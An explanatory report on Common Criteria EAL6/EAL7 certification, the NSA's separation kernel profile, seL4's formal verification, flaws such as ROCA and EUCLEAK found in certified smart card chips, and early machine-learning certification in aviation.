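EAL6 has become more common. jtsec's *CC Statistics 2024*, a yearly count by a Spanish evaluation laboratory, puts it at 9% of certificates from 2020 to 2024 and 13% in 2024 alone. It counts six EAL7 certificates in those five years. One of them, issued in the Netherlands in 2024, is missing from the portal's EAL7 total. jtsec also searches the national authorities' websites and probably found it there.

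Chips and smart cards appear to dominate EAL6. They made up 40% of all active certificates on the Common Criteria portal. In the portal's *Certified Products* (2024), chips from Samsung and STMicroelectronics held EAL6, as did NXP's JCOP 4, a card platform that includes an operating system. No database, access control, data protection, intrusion detection or network boundary product held that level. The exact share of EAL6 certificates held by chips and smart cards is uncertain because the portal doesn't publish a table of levels by product type.

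No general rule seems to require chip makers to reach EAL6. In May 2024 Samsung had smart card chips certified at both EAL5+ and EAL6+, so it could evidently sell chips at either level. The cost is probably easier to afford than it was for A1, because one certificate can support many products. One of Samsung's EAL6+ certificates covers seven chip models. A card maker that builds on a certified chip can also reuse the chip's evaluation, as Thales did with a chip from Infineon.

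The formal requirement at EAL6, a model of selected policies, is also much smaller than at A1. The 171 certificates show that an industry can routinely produce this limited kind of formal evidence, but not that it could do the same for whole designs.

### The EAL7 products and their boundaries

The best-documented EAL7 products come from five makers, and four of the entries below are generations of one maker's card software.

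| Product | Certificate | What the evaluation covered |
|---|---|---|
| Tenix Interactive Link Data Diode | US, 2005 and 2006 | A device that passes data one way |
| Gemalto ID Motion virtual machine | France, 2013 | The software that isolates a card's applications |
| ProvenCore 1.0 | France, 2019 | A small operating system for Arm processors |
| MultiApp V4 virtual machine | France, 2020 | Three parts of a card platform |
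| Arbit Data Diode 10 GbE | Germany, 2021, later renewed | The hardware of a one-way link |
| MultiApp V5.0 virtual machine | France, 2022 and 2026 | The software that runs a card's applications |
| MultiApp V5.1 virtual machine | France, 2023, with a new certificate in 2026 | The same, for a later version |
| Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode | Netherlands, 2023 | The hardware of a one-way link |

The dates of the Tenix certificates come from the research database sec-certs; lists of EAL7 products usually include the device.

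**Data diodes** let data into a secret network and let nothing out. A typical one has a light source at one end of a fibre and a detector at the other, so no signal can travel back, whatever the software does. The main security claim is that nothing that happens on the secret side can affect what the other side receives, which is Bell and LaPadula's "no write down" rule without exceptions.

The rule worked badly for the Standard Mail Guard because its users needed to send messages out. A diode avoids the problem by leaving outgoing messages to another product. Guards that let approved messages through, such as Thales Norway's TNOR Guard and Forcepoint's Data Guard, are on the portal's 2024 list at EAL4+.

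Arbit Cyber Defence Systems says its certificate applies to the hardware platform. The software that prepares files on one side and reassembles them on the other is apparently not covered. A diode also doesn't stop a malicious file from going in.

A product's EAL is a poor guide to what the product does. The portal's 2024 list includes diodes at EAL1, EAL2, EAL4+ and EAL7+. Waterfall's diode, certified at EAL4+, had the strongest attack testing. An EAL7+ diode has much more formal evidence behind it, but the property this evidence supports depends mostly on the absence of a return path. Buyers may therefore have the least need for EAL7 in the products that can reach it most easily.

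**Card virtual machines** are a harder test, because isolating programs from one another is a genuine software problem. A modern identity card can hold several small programs, called applets, for jobs such as travel documents and electronic signatures. On MultiApp V4, the EAL7 evaluation covered only three components:

- the linker, which installs applets after the card has been issued;
- the interpreter, which executes their instructions and applies the access rules;
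- the firewall, which stops applets from getting round those rules to reach one another's data.

The chip, the cryptography and nine applets that came with the card were outside this boundary. Gemalto could build on the evaluation behind its existing EAL5+ certificate, which covered the whole card platform and included AVA_VAN.5. Trusted Labs, a co-developer, built the formal model for EAL7 and had to cover only the part that keeps applets apart. A model of the whole card would also have had to describe passport checks, signatures and fingerprint matching.

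The narrow boundary put the strongest evidence where a mistake could expose every applet. But it left out cryptographic code, and ANSSI did not rate the card's cryptography as part of the EAL7 evaluation. Researchers have since found serious flaws in the cryptographic code of other certified chips. When ANSSI certified V5.0 in 2026, the laboratory did analyse the card's cryptography. It found departures from ANSSI's rules, but none that an attacker at the target level could exploit.

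The proofs can also depend on checks made before an applet reaches the card. Nguyen says Gemalto's proofs for its earlier product guaranteed safe execution of "any bytecode-verified applet", so the guarantee does not apply to an applet whose instructions have not been checked. MultiApp V4's documents include separate procedures for checking applets from Gemalto and from other companies.

The MultiApp virtual machines certified in 2020 and 2026 followed no *protection profile*, a standard set of requirements for one kind of product, so the developer wrote its own security claims. A buyer who sees "EAL7" on a card therefore has to read the security target to learn that the level applies to only part of the card.

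**ProvenCore** was the most ambitious in scope. ANSSI (2019) certified version 1.0 at EAL7 in May 2019. Its maker, ProvenRun, argues against proving only part of a system, because attackers will look for weaknesses in the rest. It claims to have proved ProvenCore's complete trusted computing base, down to the generated code. This presumably means only the operating system's own software, since a trusted computing base also includes the processor.

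ProvenCore is the best evidence that EAL7 can cover a usable operating system, although the broadest claims about the proof come from ProvenRun, the company that sells the system. ProvenRun also said that the next most secure product of its kind had reached only EAL2+, and sec-certs' *Common Criteria* shows Samsung's TEEgris at that level in February 2024.

Since earning its EAL7 certificate, ProvenRun itself has aimed lower. According to ProvenRun, ProvenCore completed an EAL5+ evaluation on a different type of processor in 2022, but the company didn't ask for a certificate. It is now seeking EAL5+ with AVA_VAN.5 for a device that stores cryptographic keys. This suggests that customers were not willing to pay much more for EAL7, since ProvenRun was well placed to sell them another EAL7 product.

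### Cost and time

No good public figure exists for the cost of an EAL6 or EAL7 evaluation. LOCK's time sheets from around 1990 are still more informative than anything certificate holders have released.

The certification dates for MultiApp V4 give a rough idea of the delay. ANSSI certified the card platform at EAL5+ on 18 December 2017 and its virtual machine at EAL7 on 28 May 2020, 29 months later. The EAL7 work may have started well after the EAL5+ certification, or some of the modelling may have started before it. The operating system had a release date of March 2017, so it was three years old when part of it reached EAL7.

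Peter Neumann had complained that products changed faster than evaluators could assess them. This is less of a problem for a smart card maker than it was for a maker of A1 systems. Gemalto could sell the card with its EAL5+ certificate while the laboratory worked on EAL7, but a firm that had promised an A1 system had nothing comparable to sell in the meantime.

### Why Europe issues nearly all of them

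France, Germany and the Netherlands had issued 175 of the 176 active certificates at EAL6 and EAL7. Recognition rules partly explain this. Under the worldwide arrangement, members treat a certificate at EAL3 or above as EAL2 unless it follows an internationally agreed profile, and those profiles go no higher than EAL4. A separate European agreement, SOG-IS, recognises levels up to EAL7 for smart cards and similar devices. Thales's 2026 certificate therefore counts as EAL7 in the countries that signed SOG-IS and as EAL2 in the rest of the worldwide arrangement.

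Fox-IT's diode may illustrate the effect of limited mutual recognition. It received an EAL4+ certificate with AVA_VAN.5 in Singapore in 2020 and the EAL7+ certificate in the Netherlands in 2023. A Singaporean buyer relying only on mutual recognition would have had to treat the Dutch certificate as EAL2, which would be a good reason to get a local one.

Competition between chip makers is a more likely reason than recognition for a European chip maker to choose EAL6 over EAL5, because SOG-IS covers both levels. Defence customers probably matter more for data diodes, and Arbit says these customers need independent checks on what they buy.

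In the United States, by contrast, none of the 181 certificates active in mid-2025 had an EAL. American evaluators check each product against a protection profile written for its type, such as network devices or disk encryption. An American developer that wants EAL7 therefore has little reason to apply at home. The NSA withdrew its own high-assurance profile for separation kernels in 2011. *IEC 15408*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that in September 2012 most members of the worldwide arrangement backed both the EAL2 limit and a move away from assurance levels altogether.

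Profiles make products easier to compare because every product of one type has to meet the same requirements. With an EAL alone, each developer can choose its own claims and boundary, as the diodes and card virtual machines show. But the American approach omits the formal evidence that EAL6 and EAL7 require. A profile can also be combined with an EAL, as makers of smart card chips do. According to jtsec, 85% of certificates in 2024 used a profile, and 80 of those certificates used the one for smart card chips.

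The European Union's scheme, EUCC, has applied since 2025 and is replacing SOG-IS. ANSSI issued its February 2026 certificate for MultiApp V5.0 under SOG-IS. sec-certs' *Common Criteria* lists French EUCC certificates from May and June 2026, which include card applets at EAL4+ and EAL5+. ICCC's *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026), a conference talk, describes 2026 as the first chance to assess the scheme's effect, so it is too early to say whether EUCC will make the top levels more or less attractive.

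## The NSA's separation kernel profile and its withdrawal in 2011

In 2003 the NSA began another attempt to get commercial operating system software backed by proof, this time using the Common Criteria. It asked for a *separation kernel*, a smaller kind of program than most A1 systems. A separation kernel divides one computer into isolated partitions and controls the flow of information between them. The computer scientist John Rushby had proposed it in 1981 because people were struggling to build and verify large security kernels. He wanted each partition to behave like a separate machine, connected to the others only by known communication lines.

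A separation kernel enforces a list of permitted information flows, which the customer supplies. Unlike a kernel built on Bell and LaPadula's rules, it has no built-in definition of what is secret.

According to *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*, by Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, the NSA gave the job of writing the requirements to four analysts from the Naval Postgraduate School and MITRE, who started from an industry group's unpublished draft. The project took four years, and the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate issued the *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* on 29 June 2007. "High robustness" was the Defense Department's top category for the strength of a product's protection and the evidence behind it.

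### What the profile required

Suppose that one computer on an aircraft runs a secret mission planner, an unclassified radio and a filter that checks outgoing messages, each in its own partition. The radio may send incoming messages directly to the planner, but the planner may send messages to the radio only through the filter, which must approve them first.

These three flows form a loop. The profile required the customer to choose a loop-free set of flows and to have good grounds for trusting any program that sends information outside it. The sensible choice here is to leave out the flow from the filter to the radio, which makes the filter the program that must be trusted. The kernel can then guarantee that drafts don't bypass the filter, but not that the filter recognises a secret. The first proofs for the Standard Mail Guard had much the same limit.

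The kernel works from two tables. One lists the flows allowed between partitions, and the other lists those allowed between individual programs and resources such as message buffers. In the draft of July 2004, a program s could use a resource r in mode m (reading or writing) only if both tables allowed it:

allowed(s, r, m) = [(s, r, m) is in the program table] and [(partition of s, partition of r, m) is in the partition table]

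Suppose the filter's partition also contains a logging program, and the program table has no entry for the logger and the radio's message buffer. Under the draft rule, the kernel blocks the logger from writing there. But in September 2006 the NSA told the analysts to rewrite the rule with three possible values (allow, deny and no entry), as in some other systems' file permissions. Under the published rule, if the program table has no entry, the kernel follows the partition table. That table lets the filter's partition write to the radio's, so the logger can send out any data.

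Levin and colleagues call the published rule more complicated and less restrictive than their original, and suggest that manufacturers make the original the default. They think either rule could form the core of the profile's required formal policy model. Two manufacturers could therefore complete valid proofs based on different rules, but only the kernel that enforced the original rule would stop the logger.

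Because customers filled in the tables themselves, one evaluated kernel could serve many purposes. But the proof did not cover the data in those tables, so someone had to make sure it was correct, as with METEOR's track data.

The analysts started with the EAL6 requirements for evidence. They added some from EAL7, including formal methods and testing down to the source code, and wrote others that were not in the Common Criteria. The profile has sections on covert channels and on the correspondence between specification, design and code. In slides for a 2010 talk, Levin and colleagues say that manufacturers could choose among several kinds of formal policy model, though the NSA seemed to encourage one.

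NIAP, the NSA-run body that issues American certificates, lists two further conditions in its *Common Criteria Evaluation and Validation Scheme Validation Report* (2007). The NSA itself would try to break into each product to show that the product could resist a highly capable attacker. The manufacturer needed a plan for keeping the rating valid after the evaluation.

The profile also required the hardware to be evaluated. According to Levin and colleagues, a product that met every requirement of EAL7 but excluded its hardware from the evaluation would not count as highly robust. The virtual machines on Gemalto's cards would have failed for that reason alone. The manufacturer had to define and specify the platform, test that it conformed to the specification, test its security and assess its vulnerabilities.

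NIAP's validators thought the profile was a very good set of requirements for certain rigorously defined applications. They warned that it was not meant for general-purpose operating systems, although one could run on top of a separation kernel.

### The one operating system that passed

In September 2008 NIAP certified INTEGRITY-178B, a real-time operating system that Green Hills Software makes for aircraft and other critical equipment. NIAP issued a second certificate on 31 January 2011. This *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) applies only to version 4.2, running on one model of circuit board with a PowerPC 750CXe processor. The 2008 certificate covered an earlier version on the same board and processor.

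Green Hills Software (2011) said when it announced the second certificate that the F-22 and F-35 fighters, the B-2 bomber, the Boeing 787 and the Airbus A380 depended on INTEGRITY-178B. But it didn't give the version or hardware used in each aircraft, so the list doesn't show how many use the certified combination.

The certificate gives the level as "EAL 6+, High Robustness", which puzzled the people who had written the profile. They had deliberately claimed no EAL, because nobody had worked out whether their extra requirements added to EAL6. They asked NIAP, which replied in December 2008 that Green Hills's security target covered "the intent of all EAL6 and some EAL7 requirements". Levin and colleagues objected that NIAP had no published criteria for deciding this. The product probably faced stricter demands than most EAL6 products, because its evaluation covered the hardware and included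 attacks by the NSA. But its grade isn't strictly comparable with the EAL6 certificates of smart card chips.

INTEGRITY-178B was the only operating system certified against the profile, but the NSA also approved another separation kernel. *Turnstile* (2007) describes a device, built on Rockwell Collins's AAMP7G processor, that passes messages between networks. The processor's microcode contains a separation kernel, and the NSA had certified it based partly on a formal proof. Putting the kernel inside the processor also meant relying on assumptions about fewer layers of hardware and software.

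### Why the NSA withdrew the profile

The profile was archived on 1 September 2011, according to sec-certs, seven months after the second certificate. In its notice, the NSA said that its work on evaluations had revealed difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity when applied to complex commodity platforms". It referred readers to an email to the affected manufacturers, a set of questions and answers, and a paper called "Separation Kernels on Commodity Workstations".

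The NSA set out its position in a paper dated March 2010. *Separation Virtual Machine Monitors*, by McDermott, Montrose and colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory, endorsed that position. The researchers agreed that separation kernels were stronger than any alternative, but also that building one on modern commodity hardware was no longer justifiable because manufacturers kept adding features. They built a prototype virtual-machine monitor as a substitute.

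So the NSA already doubted separation kernels on workstations ten months before it signed the second INTEGRITY-178B certificate. The two positions are consistent because Green Hills had certified its kernel on a fixed embedded board, which is much easier to analyse than a range of office computers. But the withdrawal also closed the certification route for embedded systems, where the NSA's published reasons are weaker.

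Aviation Today reports that in 2011 the NSA still called separation kernels "sound design choices for security-critical systems" and told industry to keep referring to the profile when building them. But the agency would stop supporting the certification of operating systems by themselves, and would instead look at the evidence for a whole system in its context. A kernel that conformed to the profile did not give the NSA enough confidence in the larger system built around it.

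### How a proof ages when the hardware changes

On the aircraft computer, the kernel keeps the radio's programs out of the planner's memory by setting up the processor's memory protection. The kernel's proof assumes that all access to memory goes through this protection. Now the manufacturer replaces the network card with a faster one that can read and write memory without going through the processor. The radio's driver can make the new card copy the planner's memory and transmit it. The kernel is unchanged and its proof is still mathematically valid, but the assumption about memory access is now false.

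Engineers can fix this with hardware that limits which memory a device can reach. They then have to show that the hardware works and that the kernel sets it up correctly before the device starts. If they can't, they should give the device only to a trusted partition.

In 2018 a European project surveyed people in the field about a possible new profile. Schulz, Hohenegger and colleagues report in *White Paper MILS Community Feedback on the Separation Kernel Protection Profile Draft* that 12 people completed the survey. Respondents raised three hardware problems. One is the danger of devices with direct access to memory. Another is that many processors run other software at a higher privilege than the kernel, which has to trust this software and normally can't inspect it. The third is that programs on different processor cores can leak information through memory caches they share. Separating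 programs safely may therefore be harder on a newer processor, even if the kernel's code moves to it unchanged.

Hence the NSA's complaints about cost and scalability. If a manufacturer supports ten boards and releases two versions of its kernel a year, it has 20 new combinations of board and software to assess. Each change may be small, but someone has to show that it doesn't undermine the old evidence. The sellers of GEMSOS had spoken of approving upgrades in weeks or months, but INTEGRITY-178B's two certificates were 28 months apart, and that was without a change of board. (The gap doesn't show how long the second evaluation took, because Green Hills may not have started it straight away.)

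The NSA had similar trouble with its High Assurance Platform, which combined commercial hardware and software so that one PC could handle several levels of secrecy. Dark Reading's *NSA Winds Down Secure Virtualization Platform Development* reports that certifying and accrediting a General Dynamics version took 18 months, by which time its components were a generation old. The programme did not rest on a formal proof, so proof can't be the only reason approval falls behind the hardware.

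### Two manufacturers disagree

In 2020, Aviation Today asked two rival manufacturers whether the profile was still relevant. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, the German maker of the PikeOS operating system, thought it was obsolete. He said NIAP withdrew it because security at high levels depends heavily on where a system is used, which evaluators can't know in advance, and because certificates need maintenance. To SYSGO's knowledge, nobody had maintained the certificates issued under the profile, so any flaws discovered after certification remained in the certified products.

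Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills conceded that this was "technically correct" about the certified version but called it irrelevant. He said Green Hills kept developing the certified code and gave customers up-to-date evidence at the level the profile had required. He added that nobody had ever recorded a vulnerability in INTEGRITY-178 in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

The two firms disagree mainly about what follows from the facts. Both accept that the certified version did not change, and sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* shows that its certificate expired in November 2014. Outsiders can't judge whether the later versions deserve the same trust, because that depends on evidence Green Hills gives to its customers. The lack of CVE entries doesn't help them much, since few independent researchers can obtain the software in a fighter aircraft.

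Green Hills Software's other evidence is better. Its *Security-Critical Overview* says that a newer version of INTEGRITY-178 is part of a US Navy training system that met the government's 2018 standards for passing data between security levels. That certification covered a whole system, as the NSA had said it wanted, but Green Hills doesn't say how much of the work concerned the kernel.

Both firms have products to sell. Jaenicke also claimed that INTEGRITY-178 was the only operating system certified at EAL6 or higher, but France had certified ProvenCore at EAL7 the year before. SYSGO's PikeOS, which atsec's *common criteria certificates* lists as a separation kernel, received an EAL5 certificate from Germany in 2022. A SYSGO employee also contributed to the 2018 survey for a new profile, so the company objects to the old profile and its unmaintained certificates, not to certifying separation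 kernels.

### seL4, a proof without a certificate

While the profile was still in force, a group led by Gerwin Klein at NICTA, an Australian research institute, formally verified the code of a small operating system kernel called seL4. The group's 2009 paper, *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, reports a machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of C implement the kernel's specification. The Orange Book had put this kind of code proof beyond A1. Researchers later proved that seL4 can work as a separation kernel.

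Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Nine of those went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse, which leaves 11 for the proof of seL4 itself. At 220 working days a year, the 20 person-years come to about two lines of verified code a day, and the 11 to between three and four. Both rates are within the two to six lines a day that Young and McHugh estimated in 1987. Better tools had made a larger and harder proof possible, but specialists were not producing verified code much faster. Klein's group expected the proof of another, similar kernel to take only six person-years.

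The group compared this with an industry rule of thumb that EAL6 certification costs $10,000 a line, or $87 million for a kernel of seL4's size. If a person-year costs $200,000, seL4's design, code and proof cost about $4.4 million, or roughly $500 a line. However, the rule of thumb may be far too high. LOCK's whole programme cost about $200 for each line of its trusted computing base, in dollars of around 1990, although LOCK never went through its formal evaluation. The seL4 figure also leaves out an independent laboratory's work and the documents it would need. The comparison therefore doesn't show that code proof is cheaper than certification, but $500 a line is low enough to make the question worth investigating.

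There seems to be no public record of a Common Criteria certificate for seL4 at any level. A company could still apply for one in Europe, but it would need a customer willing to pay for the evaluation. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct, so the company would also have to address those. The proof covered one type of Arm processor, so moving seL4 to another means redoing part of it.

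## Security flaws found in highly certified products, 2017 to 2026

Smart card chips provide the best public test of whether highly certified products resist attack. They dominate EAL6, and anyone can buy a smart card or a security key, study it and publish the results, whereas few outsiders can examine the operating system of a fighter aircraft. Since 2017, researchers have found serious flaws in several of these chips.

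| Case | Certified level | Where the flaw lay | Did an attacker need the device? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | Uncertain when the chips first passed; one affected model held EAL6+ in 2020 | Infineon's code for making RSA keys | No |
| Google Titan key (2021) | Uncertain; the chip family last passed in 2015 | NXP's elliptic-curve code | Yes, for about ten hours |
| EUCLEAK (2024) | EAL6+ for the YubiKey's chip, EAL5+ for a card with a similar chip | Infineon's elliptic-curve code | Yes, for a few minutes |
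| Kigen eSIM (2025) | At least EAL4 for the eSIM; Infineon advertised EAL6+ for the chip line | Kigen's software on an Infineon chip | Disputed |

### ROCA and Estonia's identity cards

An RSA key pair starts from two large, secret prime numbers. The public key contains their product, and the system is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from it. Infineon's library chose its primes from far fewer possibilities than it should have. Nemec (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. CRoCS, the research group that reported the flaw, says in its *Public disclosure* that the affected chips included some made as early as 2012.

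An attacker needed only the public key to recover the private key. According to Nemec, this would take one processor core less than three months for a 1,024-bit key and less than 100 years for a 2,048-bit key. Attackers can split the work, so a thousand cores could break the longer key in about five weeks.

The faulty keys still encrypted and decrypted messages correctly, so they would have passed ordinary tests. A proof that the library always returned two primes of the right length would also have succeeded. To catch the flaw, someone would have had to specify that the primes must be unpredictable, but the policy model required at EAL6 can leave out key generation.

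Few people outside Infineon and its evaluators could read the library's code, but outsiders could still detect the problem because the weak keys had a pattern that a laptop could recognise in microseconds.

Estonia used affected chips in its identity cards, which citizens also used to vote online. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes how the warning failed to reach the Estonian government. On 20 June 2017, every EU member received an incident report from Austria naming two certified card products and the company that put them together, but not Infineon. More than 100 other certificates referred to the chips in those two products. The certificate for Estonia's card was not among them, because the card used a different certified chip with the same library. The Estonian government learned of the flaw only in early September, shortly before municipal elections, and then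 had to replace the digital certificates on its citizens' cards.

### Secrets that leaked through timing and emissions

A program can do exactly what its specification requires and still reveal a secret through a *side channel*, a physical trace such as the time it takes to run or the radio waves given off as it runs. Suppose the file server's login program checks a four-digit PIN one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit. A guess with the right first digit takes slightly longer to fail. Someone who can measure the difference needs at most 40 guesses, ten for each digit, instead of 10,000. The program still accepts the right PIN and rejects all others, so a proof of that property remains valid.

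Google's Titan Security Key is a small device that people use with a password to sign in to their accounts. Lomne and Roche (2021), in *A Side Journey to Titan*, showed that an attacker could clone the key by measuring the electromagnetic emissions of its NXP chip. In slides with the same title, Roche, Lomne and colleagues date the chip family's last Common Criteria certificate to 2015, three years before Google released the key. NinjaLab, the French firm where they did the work, believes NXP's two newer chip families, both certified, are not affected.

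Roche (2024) then found a leak in Infineon's library, described in *EUCLEAK*. The time taken by one step in the library's signing calculation depended on a secret number. Infineon had tried to disguise the number by multiplying it by a random value, but that value was too short. Roche demonstrated the leak on a YubiKey 5Ci, a rival security key whose chip had been certified at EAL6+ in 2018. He also broke a smart card with a similar chip, and that card, or one very like it, was certified at EAL5+.

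Roche estimates that the flaw survived for 14 years and about 80 evaluations. The laboratories missed it in attack testing, even though they tested the smart card chips at AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding level, and had access to the source code. The formal work was not at fault, since a model of selected policies would not normally cover how long a calculation takes.

The 80 evaluations were not independent. If they had been, and each had had a 4% chance of finding the flaw, the chance that all of them would miss it would have been under 5%. But Roche's list includes seven certificates for one pair of chip models, and a laboratory that has already accepted a piece of code has less reason to examine it from scratch. Laboratories therefore examined the code from scratch far fewer than 80 times.

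The leak was avoidable. STMicroelectronics says its certified chips perform this step in constant time and are not affected. Engineers can also specify that the running time must not depend on the secret and try to prove it, though the proof requires assumptions about the processor. In later slides on EUCLEAK, Roche appears to list formal methods as a defence against remote attackers, and special protections in the hardware and cryptographic code as the defence against physical attackers.

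Combining certified parts can also produce a vulnerable product. Janovsky and colleagues discuss Minerva, a 2019 timing flaw in the certified Athena IDProtect smart card. The card used a separately certified Atmel library that offered secure and fast versions of the same functions. Atmel stated in its security target that the fast versions had no protection against some side channels, but the card's developers probably used them by mistake. Even an entirely correct evaluation of the library could have failed to prevent this.

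### Kigen's eSIM

An eSIM stores a phone subscription as software on a built-in chip instead of on a removable card. *eSIM security* describes how the research lab Security Explorations extracted a Kigen eSIM's private key in 2025. The key identified the eSIM to phone networks, and the lab used it to download, in readable form, subscriptions it had bought from AT&T, Vodafone, Orange and other operators. The subscriptions included secret keys that were supposed to stay inside a tamper-proof chip.

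The industry's rules required at least EAL4 for the eSIM. BSI's *eUICC for Consumer and IoT Devices Protection Profile* (2025) keeps that level and adds AVA_VAN.5. The flaw was in Kigen's software for running Java Card programs, small applications for smart cards. The software did not reliably check whether a program was treating one type of data as another, so a malicious program could reach memory it should not have been able to read. A high assurance level for the underlying chip was not evidence that this software was sound.

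Gemalto's EAL7 proofs for the same kind of software might not have covered this attack. They applied only to applets that had passed a check, and the program used against Kigen would presumably have failed such a check.

Kigen and Security Explorations disagree about the cause. Kigen's *Security Bulletin KGNSB-07-2025* (2025) attributes the problem to an industry test profile with publicly known keys, which let an attacker install a program. It says that most eSIMs are not vulnerable. Security Explorations replies that the test profile was only one way to get a program onto the card. It found the same faulty checks on another brand's card with a different version of Kigen's software. It had also reported similar faults in 2019 to Oracle, which develops Java Card, but Oracle dismissed them as "security concerns".

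Kigen also says that an attacker needs physical access to the device. Security Explorations disagrees and believes that someone with the right keys could install the program over the air, though it only simulated this.

### How much physical possession matters

Roche advises people to keep using the affected security keys. These keys mainly protect against phishing, in which a remote attacker tricks someone into giving up a password. To exploit EUCLEAK, a thief must take the key, open it, measure it with about €10,000 of equipment and return it before the owner notices. The thief may also need the owner's password, and must repeat the measurements for each account. Google made a similar argument about the Titan attack, according to PortSwigger's *This NXP side-channel attack can clone Google Titan 2FA keys*. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) rates EUCLEAK's severity at only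 4.9 out of 10 for Swissbit's own key.

Some of the chips' protections also worked. Roche looked for a weakness in the main part of Infineon's signing calculation and found none, then turned to the step that leaked. Lomne and Roche had also considered a direct attack on a protected commercial chip very hard, so they first studied a similar card that they could control. The protections probably stop attacks that would defeat an unprotected chip, although a side-by-side test would be better evidence.

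Most owners of a security key have good reason not to worry about attacks that require physical possession of the device. But that requirement does not excuse the evaluations for missing these flaws, because AVA_VAN.5 is supposed to show that a product can resist a skilled attacker who has the device and laboratory equipment. Attackers can also get hold of smart cards, since people carry them in public and lose them. ROCA did not require physical possession at all, because an attacker could work remotely from a public key.

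### Do higher levels go with fewer flaws?

Janovsky and colleagues looked for published flaws in Common Criteria products as a whole. They collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates, and wrote software to compare each product's name, maker and version with the US National Vulnerability Database. The software linked 362 certificates, about 7% of the total, to at least one published flaw. In a hand-checked sample of 100 certificates, 89% of the matches were right.

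About 59% of the flaws became public after the product was certified. The most common types, such as buffer overflows, were similar to those in open-source software.

The group then correlated the flaws published while each certificate was valid with the product's assurance level. A correlation of −1 would mean that products at higher levels always had fewer or milder flaws, and 0 would mean no relationship.

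| Requirement | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Attack testing (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |

The EAL had no detectable relationship with the number of flaws, although flaws were somewhat milder at higher levels. Janovsky and colleagues call the relationships with severity strong, but a correlation of −0.28 means that the EAL accounts for only about 8% of the variation in severity rankings. The severity figures also cover only products with at least one known flaw, and there were at most a few hundred of these.

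These results are weak evidence about EAL6 and EAL7, because the group left out smart cards. It had found only two distinct smart card flaws in the database, ROCA on 16 certificates and the Titan flaw on seven. The database is not the smart card industry's main channel for reporting flaws, and Kigen chose not to request an entry for the flaw in its product.

The compared products also differ in size, secrecy and popularity with researchers, all of which affect how many flaws become public. And the software counted flaws anywhere in a product, even outside the evaluated boundary. Janovsky and colleagues defend this because buyers generally expect a certificate to cover the whole product. As an example of a narrow evaluation, they cite a certified network camera whose evaluators assumed that no attacker could connect a malicious device to its local network.

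### What happened to the certificates

When a manufacturer fixes a flaw, the repaired product is no longer exactly the one that was certified. The manufacturer can request a maintenance update for a minor change or seek a new evaluation for a larger one. In the meantime, customers may have to choose between a certified product with a known flaw and a repaired product without a certificate.

After EUCLEAK, new certificates came fairly quickly. Roche told Infineon and the French and German authorities about the flaw on 19 April 2024, and Infineon reported a working fix on 26 July. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that Germany's BSI then issued three new certificates, all with 2024 in their numbers, for Infineon security chips used in computers. BSI was still analysing other products. sec-certs lists a 2026 certificate at EAL5+ for another chip family that Roche had suspected was vulnerable.

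New certificates do not repair chips already in use, and Roche says the library on most of those chips can't be updated. Yubico switched new YubiKeys to its own library in May 2024, but owners of older ones couldn't install it. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* cites early customer reports that Yubico was refusing to exchange keys for individuals. It also quotes BSI as saying that official German identity documents did not use the vulnerable combination of chip and library.

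Known flaws rarely seem to end a certificate early. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that were valid for less than a year, and only two were for products with a published flaw. They suspect makers withdraw certificates mostly for other reasons, but the public records don't give the reasons.

The group also read 25 maintenance updates issued after a flaw became public. In one case, the maker left the vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions so that users would keep it switched off. Another update, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were already public before the product was certified. Several makers argued that a flaw was outside the evaluated boundary, but their reasoning was in confidential reports.

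Kigen said it had sent its fix to millions of eSIMs by the end of June 2025, about three months after Security Explorations reported the flaw. It refused to give the lab a copy to test, and offered instead to collect the lab's cards by courier, patch them and return them. In July, the lab reported a flaw it considered more dangerous, in how the eSIMs accept software updates, and four weeks later said it had received no reply. In March 2026, Kigen (2026) announced that its eSIMs had passed the phone industry's security certification scheme, and advertised their "security patching at scale".

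## How aviation and rail certification treat machine learning, 2019 to 2026

Every certificate described so far covers a product whose behaviour people designed. A *neural network* instead gets its behaviour from examples. It is a long calculation with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer changes the weights until the outputs match the examples closely enough.

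Suppose an aircraft has a camera and a neural network that tells the crew whether the runway is clear. The developers can write a high-level requirement that the system report any vehicle on the runway. But DO-178C also calls for tracing every piece of code back to a requirement, and the developers can't point to a requirement that explains why a particular weight is 0.38. The code that runs the network is a short loop of multiplications and additions. Inspectors could trace and test that loop in the usual way and still learn almost nothing about what the network does, because that depends on the weights.

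Measuring how much of the program the tests exercise doesn't help either. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) points out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. The gear warning needed four tests, but the runway camera might need only one photograph of an empty runway, which would give no evidence that the network can recognise a truck.

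In 2019 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on certifying machine learning in aviation. It began with a gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which SAE International published in 2021. According to Bezzecchi's group, from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, the committee concluded that existing methods could not give enough confidence on their own.

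### What the regulators have done

EASA, the European regulator, wrote general guidance before approving any products. Its concept papers of 2021 and 2024 center on *learning assurance*, which means evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on inputs that were not used to train it. For the runway camera, the developers would have to specify which airports, weather and lighting the pictures must cover, set some pictures aside for testing, and record how they produced each version of the network.

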